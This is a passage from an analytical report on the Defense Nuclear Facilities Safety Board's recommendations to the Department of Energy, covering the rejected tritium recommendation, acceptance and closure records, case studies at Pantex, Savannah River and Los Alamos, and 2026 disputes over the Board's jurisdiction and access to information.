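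NNSA's administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, rejected the recommendation in September 2019. Savannah River Site Watch, a local campaign group, called this the Department's first rejection of a Board recommendation (*In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation*, 2019), though Chu had already refused parts of Recommendation 2010-1. The Board reaffirmed its recommendation on December 5, and NNSA rejected it again on January 3, 2020. The Department did not publish its final decision until June.

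It gave three main reasons for refusing:

- **Compliance.** The National Nuclear Security Administration maintained that it was "fully compliant" and already provided adequate protection.
- **Work under way.** The Department argued that its existing and proposed projects already addressed the Board's concerns.
- **Emergency planning.** It considered its emergency response adequate, partly because its plans assumed a release of all the tritium on the site, which it thought highly unlikely, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

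None of this answered the Board's main point. The Department did not dispute the Board's technical analysis at its October 2019 briefing to the Board. A plant can comply with every rule and still leave its workers in danger, and the Board exists partly to judge whether the rules are good enough. Emergency plans help most when people have time to act on them, and workers in the next building may have very little. The Department had a stronger case that losing all the tritium was unlikely, but the Board was relying on accidents that analysts had classed as credible.

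The claim about work under way was partly true. In December 2019 NNSA approved a new safety analysis that dealt with several of the Board's older concerns. But in a review the following June, the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2020) found that the calculated doses to co-located workers were still unacceptably high by the Department's own requirements. Doses to the public were also close enough to the guideline to be a concern. At Los Alamos, NNSA had argued that the average resident would receive about one five-hundredth of the boundary dose. It could not use that argument at Savannah River, because the people in most danger there worked beside the source.

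Most of the people at risk worked for the Department or its contractors, and the Board suspected that the Department had refused partly because it did not think the Board's advice should cover them, according to Leone (2020), in *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*. The Department avoided that legal question in its report to Congress. Congress had by then amended the Board's mission to name workers explicitly, which made it hard for the Department to argue that they were excluded.

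After this refusal the Board relied on the annual tritium safety report that it has required since October 2023. The Department missed the April 4 deadline for the 2026 report. On April 29 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed the report among the "newly missed" requirements, which suggests that the Department had delivered the earlier ones. The Board gave the Secretary 30 days to explain how the Department would catch up. He did not reply, and by July the Board counted the missing report as a constructive denial.

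## The record of acceptance and delay

The Secretary accepts nearly every recommendation, and the outright refusal over the tritium facilities was a rare exception. Most problems come later, when the Department takes years to do the work or changes what it had planned to do. After accepting a recommendation, the Department must still plan the work and finish it, and the finished work must make the facility safer, yet acceptance is often treated as if it were already a safety improvement.

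The Department can accept a recommendation with only a letter, which may promise less than the Board asked for. The implementation plan then sets out what was promised as a list of commitments with dates. Many of these call for documents, such as a review, a briefing or a revised standard, so the Department can complete much of a plan without changing anything inside a building.

By September 2024, for example, the Department had delivered everything it had promised under Recommendation 2020-1 on managing old buildings and equipment, mainly a study of best practices. The Board still thought the subject needed "continued leadership attention," according to DNFSB's *35th Annual Report to Congress* (2025), and had held its own hearing on it that August. The Board and the Department began to plan a joint workshop, but the Department told Congress that by September 2025 it had put the planning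 on hold while it considered the workshop's priority, costs and benefits.

### Sixty-three recommendations

In July 2026 the Department of Energy's online list, *Board Recommendations*, contained 63 recommendations. The table counts each once, under the year in its number, even if the Board later replaced it.

| Period | Recommendations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 1995–1999 | 8 | 1.6 |
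| 2000–2004 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2005–2009 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2010–2014 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2015–2019 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2020 to mid-2026 | 2 | 0.3 |

The count agrees with an older one in the Department of Energy's *About Board Recommendations*, which gave a total of 49 recommendations from 1990 to 2007, 13 of them still open. By July 2026 only three of the 63 were open: 2019-2 on the tritium facilities, 2020-1 on nuclear safety requirements and 2023-1 on moving nuclear material around Los Alamos. The Department lists 2019-2 as open although it refused the recommendation, while the Board's annual report marks it as rejected.

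The list does not record the Secretary's answers, so acceptances are harder to count. A recommendation can be counted as accepted, at least in part, if the Secretary told Congress so or if the Department wrote an implementation plan for it, since the law requires a plan only for what the Secretary accepts. By that rule, the Department's reports and the Board's records confirm at least 33 acceptances, including all seven recommendations from 1990.

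Secretaries probably accepted most or all of the other 29 as well. When the Department rejected 2019-2, Savannah River Site Watch, which had no reason to favor the Department, called it the first rejection in the Board's history. If that is right, the Department has fully and finally rejected one of the 63 recommendations.

The acceptance rate is high under any reasonable definition, but a precise percentage would mean little because some responses are hard to classify as acceptances or refusals. Secretary Chu rejected parts of 2010-1 and accepted the rest. Secretary Granholm accepted all of 2020-1 but promised only to study some of it. According to ExchangeMonitor (2020), Secretary Brouillette had earlier rejected some elements of 2020-1 because the Department was still writing the regulation they concerned, not because it disagreed with them.

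### Why the Board makes fewer recommendations

The steepest fall came between 1994 and 1995, and the subjects of the early recommendations suggest why. Nine of the first 20 concerned either Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium pits, or the reactors and a plutonium processing line at Savannah River. They covered operator training, possible plutonium in ventilation ducts and whether particular buildings were ready to restart. The Board sometimes issued two recommendations on the same subject within months. As the Cold War ended, the Department gave up on restarting most of this production, and the need for such advice largely disappeared.

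Later recommendations were often broader, such as one from 1995 on safety management in general and one from 2004 on the oversight of all complex, high-hazard nuclear work. In February 2013 the Department of Energy was tracking 422 commitments under 13 recommendations, an average of 32 each, according to its *Recommendation Commitments Performance Report by Recommendation* (2013). The Board is too small to follow six new sets of commitments that large every year.

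The Board could also raise a problem without issuing a recommendation. Only one of the 22 pieces of substantive correspondence it sent the Department in 2024 was a recommendation. The rest included letters about fire protection at Pantex, lithium-ion batteries in Nevada and the air monitors at the waste repository.

The rate fell again after 2012. The Board issued 26 recommendations from 1995 to 2012, about three every two years, but has issued only six since. In January 2013 Congress added a draft stage, which made each recommendation slower. The Board issued none numbered 2016, 2017 or 2018, years that overlap with the quarrels among its members. It then lost its quorum twice, and since October 2025 it has had no clear power to issue recommendations. The timing does not show how much each of these contributed to the decline, or whether the Board also held back advice that it expected the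 Secretary to refuse.

### How long it takes to close one

The statutory procedure has no step for closing a recommendation. In practice the Department sends the Board evidence that it has kept its commitments, and the Board decides whether the safety problem is resolved. This practice was less settled at first, when James Watkins, the Secretary from 1989 to 1993, wrote that the Department considered a group of early recommendations closed. The group included Recommendation 90-3, on Hanford's waste tanks, and the Department planned no further action on it.

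The Board does not always agree with the Department that a recommendation has been carried out. In January 2007 the Department asked it to close a recommendation from 2002. The Board sent staff to check conditions in the field, then decided that July to keep the recommendation open, according to DNFSB's *2002 Recommendations Calendar* (2007).

The table covers the 15 of the 60 closed recommendations that have reasonably clear start and end dates. Many of the early dates come from calendars that the Board kept for each year's recommendations, including its *1991 Recommendations Calendar* (1996), *1993 Recommendations Calendar* (1999) and *1994 Recommendations Calendar* (2008). The dates for two 1992 recommendations come from the Board's *DOE's Facility Representative Program at Defense Nuclear Facilities* (1992) and the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 92-6, Operational Readiness Reviews*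 (2004).

| Recommendation | Issued | Closed | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-1, safety standards | March 1991 | October 1992 | 1.6 |
| 92-2, Department representatives at facilities | May 1992 | October 1996 | 4.3 |
| 92-6, reviews before startup | July 1992 | October 1995 | 3.3 |
| 93-1, use of standards | January 1993 | March 1999 | 6.2 |
| 94-1, leftover nuclear material | May 1994 | April 2008 | 13.9 |
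| 94-2, low-level waste | September 1994 | December 1999 | 5.3 |
| 94-3, earthquake safety at Rocky Flats | September 1994 | May 1999 | 4.7 |
| 94-4, accidental chain reactions at Y-12 | September 1994 | March 1999 | 4.5 |
| 94-5, integration of safety rules | December 1994 | June 1999 | 4.4 |
| 2000-1, leftover nuclear material | Early 2000 | December 2013 | About 14 |
| 2005-1, packaging of nuclear material | 2005 | April 2014 | About 9 |
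| 2009-2, Los Alamos plutonium building | 2009 | January 2017 | About 7 |
| 2010-1, safety analysis rules | October 2010 | 2016 | 5 to 6 |
| 2012-1, Building 235-F at Savannah River | May 2012 | May 2025 | 13.0 |
| 2019-1, Pantex | February 2019 | January 2025 | 5.9 |

The median is between five and six years, but this figure is rough because the 15 recommendations come disproportionately from the early 1990s and from well-documented disputes. The table leaves out 92-1, which the Board replaced with a fuller version after five months (DNFSB, *1992 Recommendations Calendar*, 1997). It also leaves out 90-2, on design and construction standards, which the Board closed in October 1995 according to the Department's records, but in June 2001 according to DNFSB's *DOE High Priority Defense Nuclear Facilities* (1990).

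The Board closed recommendations in bursts. The Department told Congress that in 1999 it finished work on nine recommendations and proposed closing them (Department of Energy, 2000). The Board closed at least five that year.

A recommendation can also stay open long after most of the work is done. In February 2013 the Department had completed 92 percent of its commitments under 2000-1 and 95 percent of those under a 2002 recommendation on administrative controls, safety steps that depend on people following rules. It did not ask the Board to close the 2002 recommendation until March 2014 (ExchangeMonitor, 2014). *DNFSB Closes Recommendation on Nuclear Materials Packaging* (Schneider and Fletcher, 2014) reports that the Board closed 2005-1, on packaging, a year after the Department had completed every commitment, and still asked for an updated schedule. Time to closure therefore overstates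 how long the Department took to act on some problems.

### Leftover plutonium and uranium: 94-1 and 2000-1

The end of the Cold War left nuclear material in tanks and containers not designed for long storage. In May 1994 the Board recommended a faster schedule for making the material safe. In early 2000 it issued a second recommendation, which ranked the dangers. Liquids were generally the worst, because they spread easily and can collect in a shape that starts a chain reaction. The Board was most concerned about solutions of highly enriched uranium in tanks outside the H-Canyon plant at Savannah River. Plutonium metal and powder stored in ordinary air, especially in damp climates, ranked next, followed by poorly packaged residues containing plutonium.

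The Department delivered its first plan in December 1994, withdrew it seven weeks later and submitted another in February 1995. It missed the one-year limit and issued new versions of the plan in December 1998, January 2000, May 2000 and January 2001. With the May 2000 version, which covered both recommendations, the Department proposed closing the first, 94-1. The Board kept it open for eight more years, and in March 2001 used a reporting requirement to obtain another updated plan.

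The work clearly moved at different speeds at different sites, though the dates of these revisions don't show why they were made. In April 2004 the Department reported that it had stabilized and packaged certain materials at Lawrence Livermore. A week later it sent the Board a revised plan for removing radioactive sludge from the K Basins at Hanford, two pools that had held spent reactor fuel.

The sludge was still there when the Board closed 2000-1 in December 2013, as Kenneth Fletcher reported in the trade publication NS&D Monitor. The Department had completed 47 of the 50 commitments in its plan. Removing the sludge was one of the remaining three, and the other two concerned steel vessels and nuclear material at Los Alamos, which an existing project was due to deal with. The Board could stop pursuing the sludge because a consent order on the Hanford cleanup, enforceable by another party,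 already required the Department to remove it. The Board cannot obtain enforceable commitments itself.

Most of the material reached a more stable form, which improved safety. This took more than 19 years, from the first recommendation to the closure of the second.

### Safety culture at the Hanford waste plant: 2011-1

The Board sometimes recommends changes that are difficult to verify. In 2011, for example, it made a recommendation about the safety culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant, which the Department is building at Hanford to turn tank waste into glass. Safety culture means the habits and attitudes that determine whether workers report hazards and whether managers listen.

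The Department put its deputy secretary in charge of the response, a more senior official than it had assigned to any of the other 12 recommendations it was tracking. By February 2013 it had completed 14 of its 27 commitments, and one was overdue. The Board has since closed the recommendation.

These figures are weak evidence of whether engineers at the plant felt safer pointing out design faults. An agency can count completed reviews and training courses, but attitudes can deteriorate again after those are finished. Better evidence would come from repeated anonymous surveys and from records of what happened to people who raised concerns.

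### A change of plan at Savannah River: 2012-1

Building 235-F dates from the 1950s. Work there ended in the early 2000s, but plutonium-238 remained in some of its sealed process enclosures. A fire could have released it and endangered workers nearby. The Board issued a recommendation in May 2012, and the Department's plan included removing material. By February 2013 the Department had completed one of its 28 commitments.

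Over the following years workers removed some of the plutonium, along with things that could burn or start a fire. In May 2020 the Department wrote a new plan that aimed to eliminate the risk of fire instead of removing more plutonium. Six weeks later it reported that it had completed every action in the new plan.

There were safety reasons for the change. If nothing in the building can burn, the plutonium is much less likely to escape, and digging it out would expose workers to it. In November 2021 the Board required annual reports on inspections for structural damage and spreading contamination, and it did not close the recommendation until May 2025. An inspection a year earlier had found two minor leaks of air into the enclosures but no sign that contamination had spread. The Board considered the danger smaller than in 2012 but not gone, because some plutonium will stay in the building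 until the Department dismantles it.

### Falling objects at Pantex: 2019-1

In February 2019 the Board found that the Pantex plant did not adequately control some accidents that could happen while technicians were handling nuclear explosives and could severely harm workers and the public. A tool or a falling technician could strike a weapon, and in certain work cells, debris from wood-framed false ceilings could also strike one. The Board also found that officials and the contractor had been unable to fix known defects in the safety analyses.

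The Department accepted the recommendation within two months and sent the Board a plan in July. The Board concluded that the plan's wording "in fact reject[ed] significant parts" of what the Secretary had accepted. It reaffirmed the recommendation in August, as if the Secretary had refused it, and gave the Department until late September to accept or reject it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019).

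The law does not clearly allow this, since it provides for reaffirmation only after the Secretary rejects some part of a recommendation. But it worked, and at a public meeting that December NNSA agreed to rewrite the plan. The two staffs met often over the following months, and in September 2020 the Board told the Secretary that the new version showed real acceptance. When Secretary Granholm gave a similarly qualified acceptance of Recommendation 2020-1 a year later, the Board noted its reservations and let the plan go ahead.

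The Department had until June 2021 to carry out the new plan, counting one year from the revised version. In June 2023 it changed the plan again, merging two commitments on special tools into a larger effort to set performance standards for all of the plant's safety features. It would now deliver one upgraded safety analysis, for the B61 bomb, as a model, along with a schedule for the others, instead of upgrading them all by the end of the plan. In January 2024, two years and seven months after the legal limit, it reported that it had completed all 69 commitments.

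The Board still did not close the recommendation. NNSA had said it would check whether the changes had worked, and the Board asked for a briefing on the results. It received the briefing that December. The Board's staff reviewed the B61 analysis and found that NNSA had corrected most of the problems for that weapon. In January 2025 the Board closed the recommendation but named three remaining concerns, including an assumption in the safety analyses that workers would follow procedures. NNSA was still upgrading analyses for other weapons and planned to finish by December 2025.

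This is the clearest success among the accepted recommendations. The plant got new controls and better tools, and someone checked them before the Board closed the case. But the safety gains were still incomplete when the case closed, and the early dispute over what acceptance meant delayed an agreed plan by nearly a year.

### Moving nuclear material at Los Alamos: 2023-1

The Board's latest recommendation concerns trucks that carry radioactive material between buildings at Los Alamos, on roads near the edge of the site. The laboratory's safety document for this work did not identify all the hazards or analyze every important accident. NNSA had approved it because it followed a method accepted in the Department's rules. The Board objected to both the document and the rules.

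The Board raised the problem in a letter in January 2022, after a staff review the previous year. The Department agreed that September to address the concerns but, in the Board's view, dealt with only some of them. In March 2023 the contractor introduced temporary precautions on instructions from NNSA's local office, and that August it wrote them into its safety documents. The Board then issued its recommendation in January 2024.

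The recommendation asked for a new safety document, stricter rules for transport at every site, a check on whether other sites had the same weakness, and an independent study of why the Department had missed it. The Board feared that without better rules, Los Alamos or another site could return to an inadequate document.

The Department accepted the recommendation in May 2024 and sent a plan with six deliverables on October 7. The Board replied that the planned study did not fully cover the Department's own failure of oversight. In August 2025 the Department delivered its report on conditions at other sites. It had started on another deliverable when it paused work on its standards and directives. The one-year limit passed on October 7, 2025, with the work unfinished.

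### The position in mid-2026

DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that in the first half of 2026 the Department completed none of the implementation plan commitments that had come due or were still outstanding. These commitments came from two of the three open recommendations. The third, on tritium, has no plan because the Department refused the recommendation.

Six of the 17 commitments under Recommendation 2020-1 were outstanding, all of them overdue. Two of these, the proposal to amend Part 830 and the guidance on using older hazard standards, were due on September 1, 2025, according to a list in DNFSB (2025).

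The Department's explanation for the delay, the pause to address Executive Orders, is only partly convincing. While the Department held back changes it had promised the Board, it was revising other basic nuclear safety rules, as the Board pointed out in a March 2026 letter. In May the Department issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several of its regulations. It could change its rules but put other changes first.

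The Department had missed deadlines before. In February 2013, 25 of its 422 commitments were overdue, 18 of them by at least three months. But it had completed 294, and work was progressing under almost every recommendation. Delivering nothing under any plan for half a year is a different kind of failure from finishing a project late.

### Whether acceptance shows influence

In the Department's report to Congress for 1990, Watkins called the Board's oversight valuable and measured that value by his acceptance of all seven of its recommendations. Many organizations judge their advice by how often it is accepted, but a high acceptance rate could also mean that the adviser was timid or that the Department was going to act anyway.

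The Board could keep its acceptance rate high by recommending only what the Secretary is likely to accept. The Department now comments on each draft, which helps the Board predict the Secretary's response. The Board also has reason to avoid a public refusal, which would show that the Secretary can ignore it. The drop in the number of recommendations is consistent with the Board holding back for these reasons.

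The record since 2018 fits less well with the idea that the Board chose easy requests. Of the four recommendations since then, the Department rejected one twice and initially rejected most of another. It accepted a third, but with a plan that the Board considered a refusal. The fourth, on Los Alamos, started fairly smoothly, but the Department has not finished it. Four cases are too few to settle whether the Board was choosing easy requests, and they provide no information about any recommendations it decided not to make.

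Other causes are harder to rule out. The temporary precautions at Los Alamos came before the recommendation, so it can't have caused them. They did follow the Board's letter of January 2022, which may have affected the trucks more than the formal recommendation did. Or NNSA's local office may have recognized the danger on its own.

At the tritium facilities, by contrast, some improvements followed a refusal. The Board had asked for better controls and emergency preparation, but the Department refused, saying it was already working on safety there. NNSA has since installed fire barriers where it stores tritium containers, and in 2024 the site practiced for an accident with more casualties than it could handle alone. A count of acceptances would leave out any contribution the Board made to these changes.

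Pantex provides the best evidence of the Board's influence. By the Board's account, some planned improvements at the plant had remained unfinished for more than a decade, so the Department already knew about problems there. The Department then wrote a weak plan. After the Board objected, the Department publicly promised to strengthen the plan, and later completed it. The change in the plan is hard to explain without the Board, though much of this account comes from the Board's own report.

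Better evidence would start with the Department's budgets and schedules from before each draft recommendation. If a repair already had money and a completion date, the Board probably changed little. If it had been on a list for years and received money soon after the Board intervened, the Board has a stronger claim to credit. Comparing drafts with final texts would show how often the Board makes concessions before it publishes. That comparison would have to include abandoned drafts, which the law does not require the Board to release, so an auditor such as GAO could make it more easily than an outside researcher.

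Researchers could also compare similar buildings, one covered by a recommendation and one not. This would be difficult at sites like Pantex, where NNSA is extending the same improvements from one weapon to the others. They would need to measure physical changes, such as how much loose plutonium workers had packaged or whether a sprinkler system would survive an earthquake. Completed commitments and lower dose estimates are poor substitutes. In 2021 NNSA approved a strategy for reducing the risk to workers near the tritium facilities that consisted mostly of new calculations. The Board objected that the calculations did not make anyone safer unless NNSA also improved the equipment.

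The Board cannot currently make recommendations, but a slowdown in safety work would not by itself show that its recommendations had mattered. During the same period, the Department stopped work on standards, changed its workforce and cut back its cooperation with the Board, and any of these changes could also cause a slowdown.

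## Which facilities and hazards fall under the Board

The Board can make recommendations, investigate and demand information only within the limits Congress set in its statute. Those limits apply to individual facilities, not whole sites, so the Board might oversee one building and have no authority over the one next to it. For three decades the Board and the Department settled most of the difficult cases in practice. Since early 2026 the Department has reopened some of them, and the two agencies disagree about who has the right to decide.

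### The definition and its exclusions

The text that DNFSB publishes defines two kinds of defense nuclear facility. The first is a "production facility or utilization facility" that the Secretary controls and that operates for national security purposes. Broadly, these are plants that make or use significant amounts of nuclear material. The second is a nuclear waste storage facility under the Secretary's control.

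Congress excluded four groups of production and utilization facilities:

- **Naval propulsion.** The Board has no role in the program that builds reactors for Navy ships, which operates under a 1982 executive order.
- **Transport.** The law leaves out any facility or activity "involved with the transportation of nuclear explosives or nuclear material."
- **Civilian work.** A facility must conduct "atomic energy defense activities" to count. In 2020 GAO noted that the Department's Office of Science had no defense nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, though the Board oversees the Y-12 weapons plant there.
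- **The United States Enrichment Corporation.** Congress added this exclusion in 1992 for a government company that enriched uranium. The company went private in 1998.

A separate exclusion covers NRC-licensed waste storage facilities that the government develops under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The NRC does not license the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, so the Board oversees it.

The 1988 law excluded the civilian facilities from the Board's oversight, and the exclusion is still in the statute. But the law also ordered the Board to study whether those facilities needed an outside overseer and to include the answer in its first annual report.

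### The safety of atomic weapons

The statute also excludes "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions. But it gives the Board access to "any information on atomic weapons" that the Department holds and that is "necessary to carry out the functions of the Board."

The Board therefore judges whether technicians can safely take a warhead apart, but not whether the warhead's design would keep it from detonating in an aircraft crash. To assess the disassembly work, the Board needs to know how the explosive and the detonators react to heat, impact and electric current, and the law gives it access to that information.

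### Assembling and dismantling warheads at Pantex

The 1988 law excluded facilities and activities involved with "the assembly or testing of nuclear explosives," as well as transport, from the Board's authority. In December 1991 Congress removed the words about assembly and testing, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The contents page of the Board's *Annual Report to Congress* (1992) lists the change as "Inclusion of Pantex and Nevada Test Site Within Board's Jurisdiction."

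The Department acted on the new law in February 1994, when it sent the Board material on its orders for assembling, dismantling and testing nuclear explosives at both sites, according to DNFSB's *Rec. 93-1 Standards Utilization in Defense Nuclear Facilities*. From 1993 to 2018 the Board's staff attended meetings at Pantex where NNSA evaluated the safety of work on nuclear explosives. In 2019 the Secretary accepted a recommendation about that work.

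The Board's remit clearly covers plant work on nuclear weapons, because Congress wrote an exclusion for that work and then repealed it. It is less clear whether the remit covers parts of the weapon that also protect the people handling it, such as a device that blocks stray current. These parts belong to the weapon's design, but the plant's safety basis may rely on them.

### Subcritical experiments in Nevada

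In a subcritical experiment, scientists use high explosive to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA carries out these experiments underground at the Nevada National Security Site. The 1991 amendment extended the Board's oversight to both testing and assembly.

The experiments also affect the safety of the buildings where they take place. NNSA must have two analyses for each experiment to make sure the device does not bring new hazards into the site's nuclear facilities, according to DNFSB's *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026). One of the analyses usually goes through a formal check of whether the experiment would undermine the controls in the facility's safety basis or require changes to that safety basis.

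NNSA now takes a narrower view of the Board's role in Nevada. DNFSB told Congress that in June 2026 NNSA refused to give the Board's staff a schedule of upcoming experiments because the document "extends beyond the specific mission and operational focus of the DNFSB." NNSA also blacks out passages in its reports to the Board that it considers to be about other kinds of facilities. Some of the work in Nevada does fall outside the Board's remit, but the schedule also covers experiments inside defense nuclear facilities, and the Board cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage describes a danger to one of them.

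The Board's staff raised the refusals with the general counsel of NNSA's Nevada office in April, according to the *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (DNFSB, 2026). The dispute was still in the news in late November, when the Nevada Independent published *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

### Moving material within a site

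Read literally, the transport exclusion covers a truck carrying plutonium between two buildings at Los Alamos, because the statute does not distinguish between roads inside the site and public highways.

In practice, both agencies have treated such trips as within the Board's oversight. The Board's most recent recommendation concerns them, and the Secretary accepted it. Gregory Sosson, a senior Department official, still counted them among the open safety priorities in April 2026, a month after he signed a memorandum telling field offices to keep the Board within its legal limits.

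The practice makes sense if Congress meant to exclude only the separate system that ships weapons and material across the country. A truck that stays on site is part of a plant's operations, and a crash can expose workers in neighboring buildings. But the statute's wording favors the opposite reading, and a Secretary's acceptance does not change it. The Department would have a better textual argument against the Board's authority over on-site transport than it has at Pantex.

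### A factory without nuclear material

A non-nuclear building can endanger a nuclear one, for example if it fails to supply water to the nuclear building's sprinklers. The definition of a defense nuclear facility does not cover such a building. The Board's 2025 investigation of weapon components tested how far its authority extends in these cases.

The components came from the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in the stockpile. Some of these parts protect workers at Pantex from accidents as severe as an unintended nuclear detonation. Many arrive sealed, so Pantex cannot inspect them and relies on Kansas City's checks.

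Summers and Lee acknowledged that Kansas City is not a defense nuclear facility. They claimed authority over the plant's quality checks only "for the limited purpose" of overseeing work at Pantex. NNSA cooperated, and investigators interviewed about 40 current and former employees at Kansas City and at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of the parts. The investigators found no immediate problem with any specific component, but they learned that the plant had received permission to use more than 300 gauges that may not have been accurate enough for accepting parts.

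The Board had a stronger legal basis for requesting information than for opening an investigation. The statute lets it investigate events and practices "at" a defense nuclear facility, and Kansas City measured the parts outside such a facility. The Board could argue that it was investigating Pantex's reliance on parts it cannot inspect. The Secretary must give the Board access to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary for its work, whether or not they are at a defense nuclear facility. Contractors have a separate duty to cooperate, but only if they operate defense nuclear facilities, and only as far as their contracts or their consent allow.

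The Board's reasoning risks bringing almost any supplier under its authority. The Board avoided this by investigating only the parts that safety at Pantex depends on, which is a workable limit.

### How the Department tried to exclude workers and low-hazard buildings

In April 2017 a council of the Department's national laboratory directors complained that the Board had become a "de facto regulator" of all the Department's operations, even those unrelated to nuclear weapons. The following year the Department issued Order 140.1, which gave its staff new instructions on dealing with the Board. According to GAO, the order narrowed the Board's remit in two ways.

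The order defined public health and safety as the safety of people "beyond the site boundaries." Under that definition, an accident that killed everyone in a plutonium building but released nothing past the fence would not have been the Board's concern. The order also did not apply to facilities in Hazard Category 3, where an accident could seriously harm only people close by, or to facilities with lower hazards. Department officials' sole justification for excluding these facilities was that accidents there could hurt only workers, and that the Board had no authority to protect workers.

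The Department had some basis for its view of workers. The original law referred only to "public health and safety" and did not define "public." The Secretary argued that the Atomic Energy Act treats radiation exposure of the public differently from exposure at work. A draft legal opinion also relied on the act's definition of "public liability" and on part of the 1988 law's legislative history.

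But the Department had accepted for decades that the Board's oversight covered workers. The Board told Congress in February 1991 that "public" included workers. From 1990 on, it issued at least seven recommendations on worker safety, and the Department accepted them all without questioning the Board's authority. The Department also discussed the Board's work on worker safety in its own reports to Congress from 1992 to 2015. GAO found that the Department had not given a reasoned explanation for changing its position, and that nothing in the statute supported excluding hazards by category.

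Congress settled both questions in December 2019 by adding the health and safety of "employees and contractors" to the Board's mission and requiring the Secretary of Energy to provide access "without regard to the hazard or risk category" of a facility. The Department replaced the order in June 2020.

The amendments still matter because the Department controls both its site boundaries and its own rules. In early 2026 NNSA's Nevada office directed a change in how it defines the site's boundary. The Board's staff asked whether this could change the safety classification of a building's structures, since the Department calculates public doses at the boundary. Under the 2018 order, a new boundary would also have changed whose safety the Board could consider. At Pantex, NNSA has approved permanent exemptions from the safety basis rules for two operations that store or stage material. Both operations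 remain under the Board's jurisdiction because the statutory definition does not depend on those rules.

### Who decides what the Board may examine

The statute gave the Board access to whatever it "considers necessary to carry out its responsibilities." The 2018 order also left out this wording, in effect letting the Department decide what access was necessary. In 2019 Congress kept the wording and changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access." It also specified that the Secretary may deny information "only" to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

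The Department returned to the question in a March 10, 2026, memorandum to its field managers. James McConnell of NNSA and Sosson, representing the Office of Environmental Management, signed it. The Board attached a copy to its April 29 letter to the Secretary. McConnell and Sosson accepted that the Department must cooperate with work the statute authorizes. But they instructed officials who believe a request "may be outside" the Board's authority, or who are unsure, to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters for legal review.

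The best argument for the Department starts with the words "its responsibilities." Congress defined those responsibilities and excluded some subjects from them. If the Board could decide for itself what they include, it could demand the Navy's reactor files by calling them necessary, and the exclusions would mean very little. The memorandum cites no legislative history, though the debates of 1987 and 1988 give its position some support, because Congress deliberately chose an adviser with limited powers. But Congress mainly feared that an outsider would stop production, and giving the Board access to documents would not do that.

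The Department's case is weakest in claiming that its officials may withhold information while they decide whether a subject is within the Board's remit. The memorandum cites the section on the Secretary's duties, but both grounds for refusal in that section concern the person requesting the information, not its subject. The Department could argue that a staff member reviewing something outside the Board's remit does not need the information for their duties. Board officials told GAO in 2020 that they feared the Department would interpret its power to refuse too broadly, and the Board and the Department signed an agreement on access in 2022. Even read broadly, the law gives this power to the Secretary, whereas the memorandum tells field officials to withhold information whenever they have doubts. The memorandum also repeatedly cites the weapons exclusion without mentioning the sentence that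 grants access to weapons information.

The Board relies on the words "considers necessary" and on Congress's response to the 2018 order. Its letter also quotes the congressional negotiators' report on the 1991 law. The negotiators expected that the Board might sometimes "require access to atomic weapons information" and that the Secretary would provide it. The report is strong evidence because the same law brought Pantex under the Board.

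The Board's weakest premise is that the phrase "considers necessary" lets it define its own responsibilities. The phrase clearly lets the Board decide what information it needs for a task within its remit, but it is less clear that the Board may also decide which tasks fall within that remit. In 2019 Congress clarified the law to reject the Department's position on workers and hazard categories, but it did not give the Board the final word on every future dispute.

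The statute names no one to settle such a dispute. It provides for judicial review of the Board's activities but does not mention the Secretary's refusals. On March 18 the Board's acting general counsel sent its objections to the top lawyers at the Department and NNSA and asked for a meeting. They had not replied by April 29.

The Board has the better argument whenever its request for information plausibly relates to a defense nuclear facility. In those cases the Department should provide the information first and dispute the Board's authority afterward. Providing a document by mistake does little harm, because the Board's staff hold security clearances and the law bars the Board from publishing protected information. Wrongly withholding one can leave a hazard unexamined, and the Board cannot easily show that a document matters without seeing it. The Department's argument is stronger for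 subjects that Congress plainly excluded, such as naval reactors.

### The Pantex electrical testers

Technicians at Pantex use electrical testers on nuclear explosives while assembling, dismantling and refurbishing them. A faulty tester could send current into a weapon, which the Board considers a significant hazard. The testers also confirm that certain safety components inside the weapon are working. The plant's safety basis relies on both the testers and those components.

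The Board's staff began reviewing the safety of the testers and asked for 33 documents: four from NNSA headquarters, 16 from Pantex and 13 from Sandia. NNSA took part in discussions at Pantex on January 28 and 29, 2026, and with Sandia on February 10. On March 11, NNSA paused its support, including delivering documents, while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction.

The memorandum is dated March 10, but both officials signed it digitally on March 11, the day of the pause. The timing suggests a connection, though the Board's account does not mention NNSA citing the memorandum as the reason for the pause.

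NNSA could argue that judging a tester requires judging how the weapon responds to electricity, which is a matter of weapon safety. This argument has some merit for the Sandia documents, which may describe the weapon's design. But the testers are equipment that workers use inside a defense nuclear facility, and NNSA relies on them in that facility's safety basis. The statute expressly allows the Board to analyze safety documents from such facilities. If the staff need design information to do that, the weapons clause gives the Board access to it.

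The exclusion still limits what the Board may conclude. The Board can ask whether a tester might deliver too much current and whether the plant would notice the fault in time, but it should not tell NNSA to redesign a detonator to withstand more current. NNSA could have insisted on that limit without withholding all the documents, including Pantex's own on how it uses and maintains its testers.

Four months later, NNSA still had not given the Board the result of its legal review. The Board told Congress on July 10 that it had been unable to carry out the safety review. Neither the statute nor the memorandum sets a deadline for deciding questions of jurisdiction, so NNSA can block a safety review indefinitely without ruling that the Board lacks authority.

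## What the Department must let the Board see

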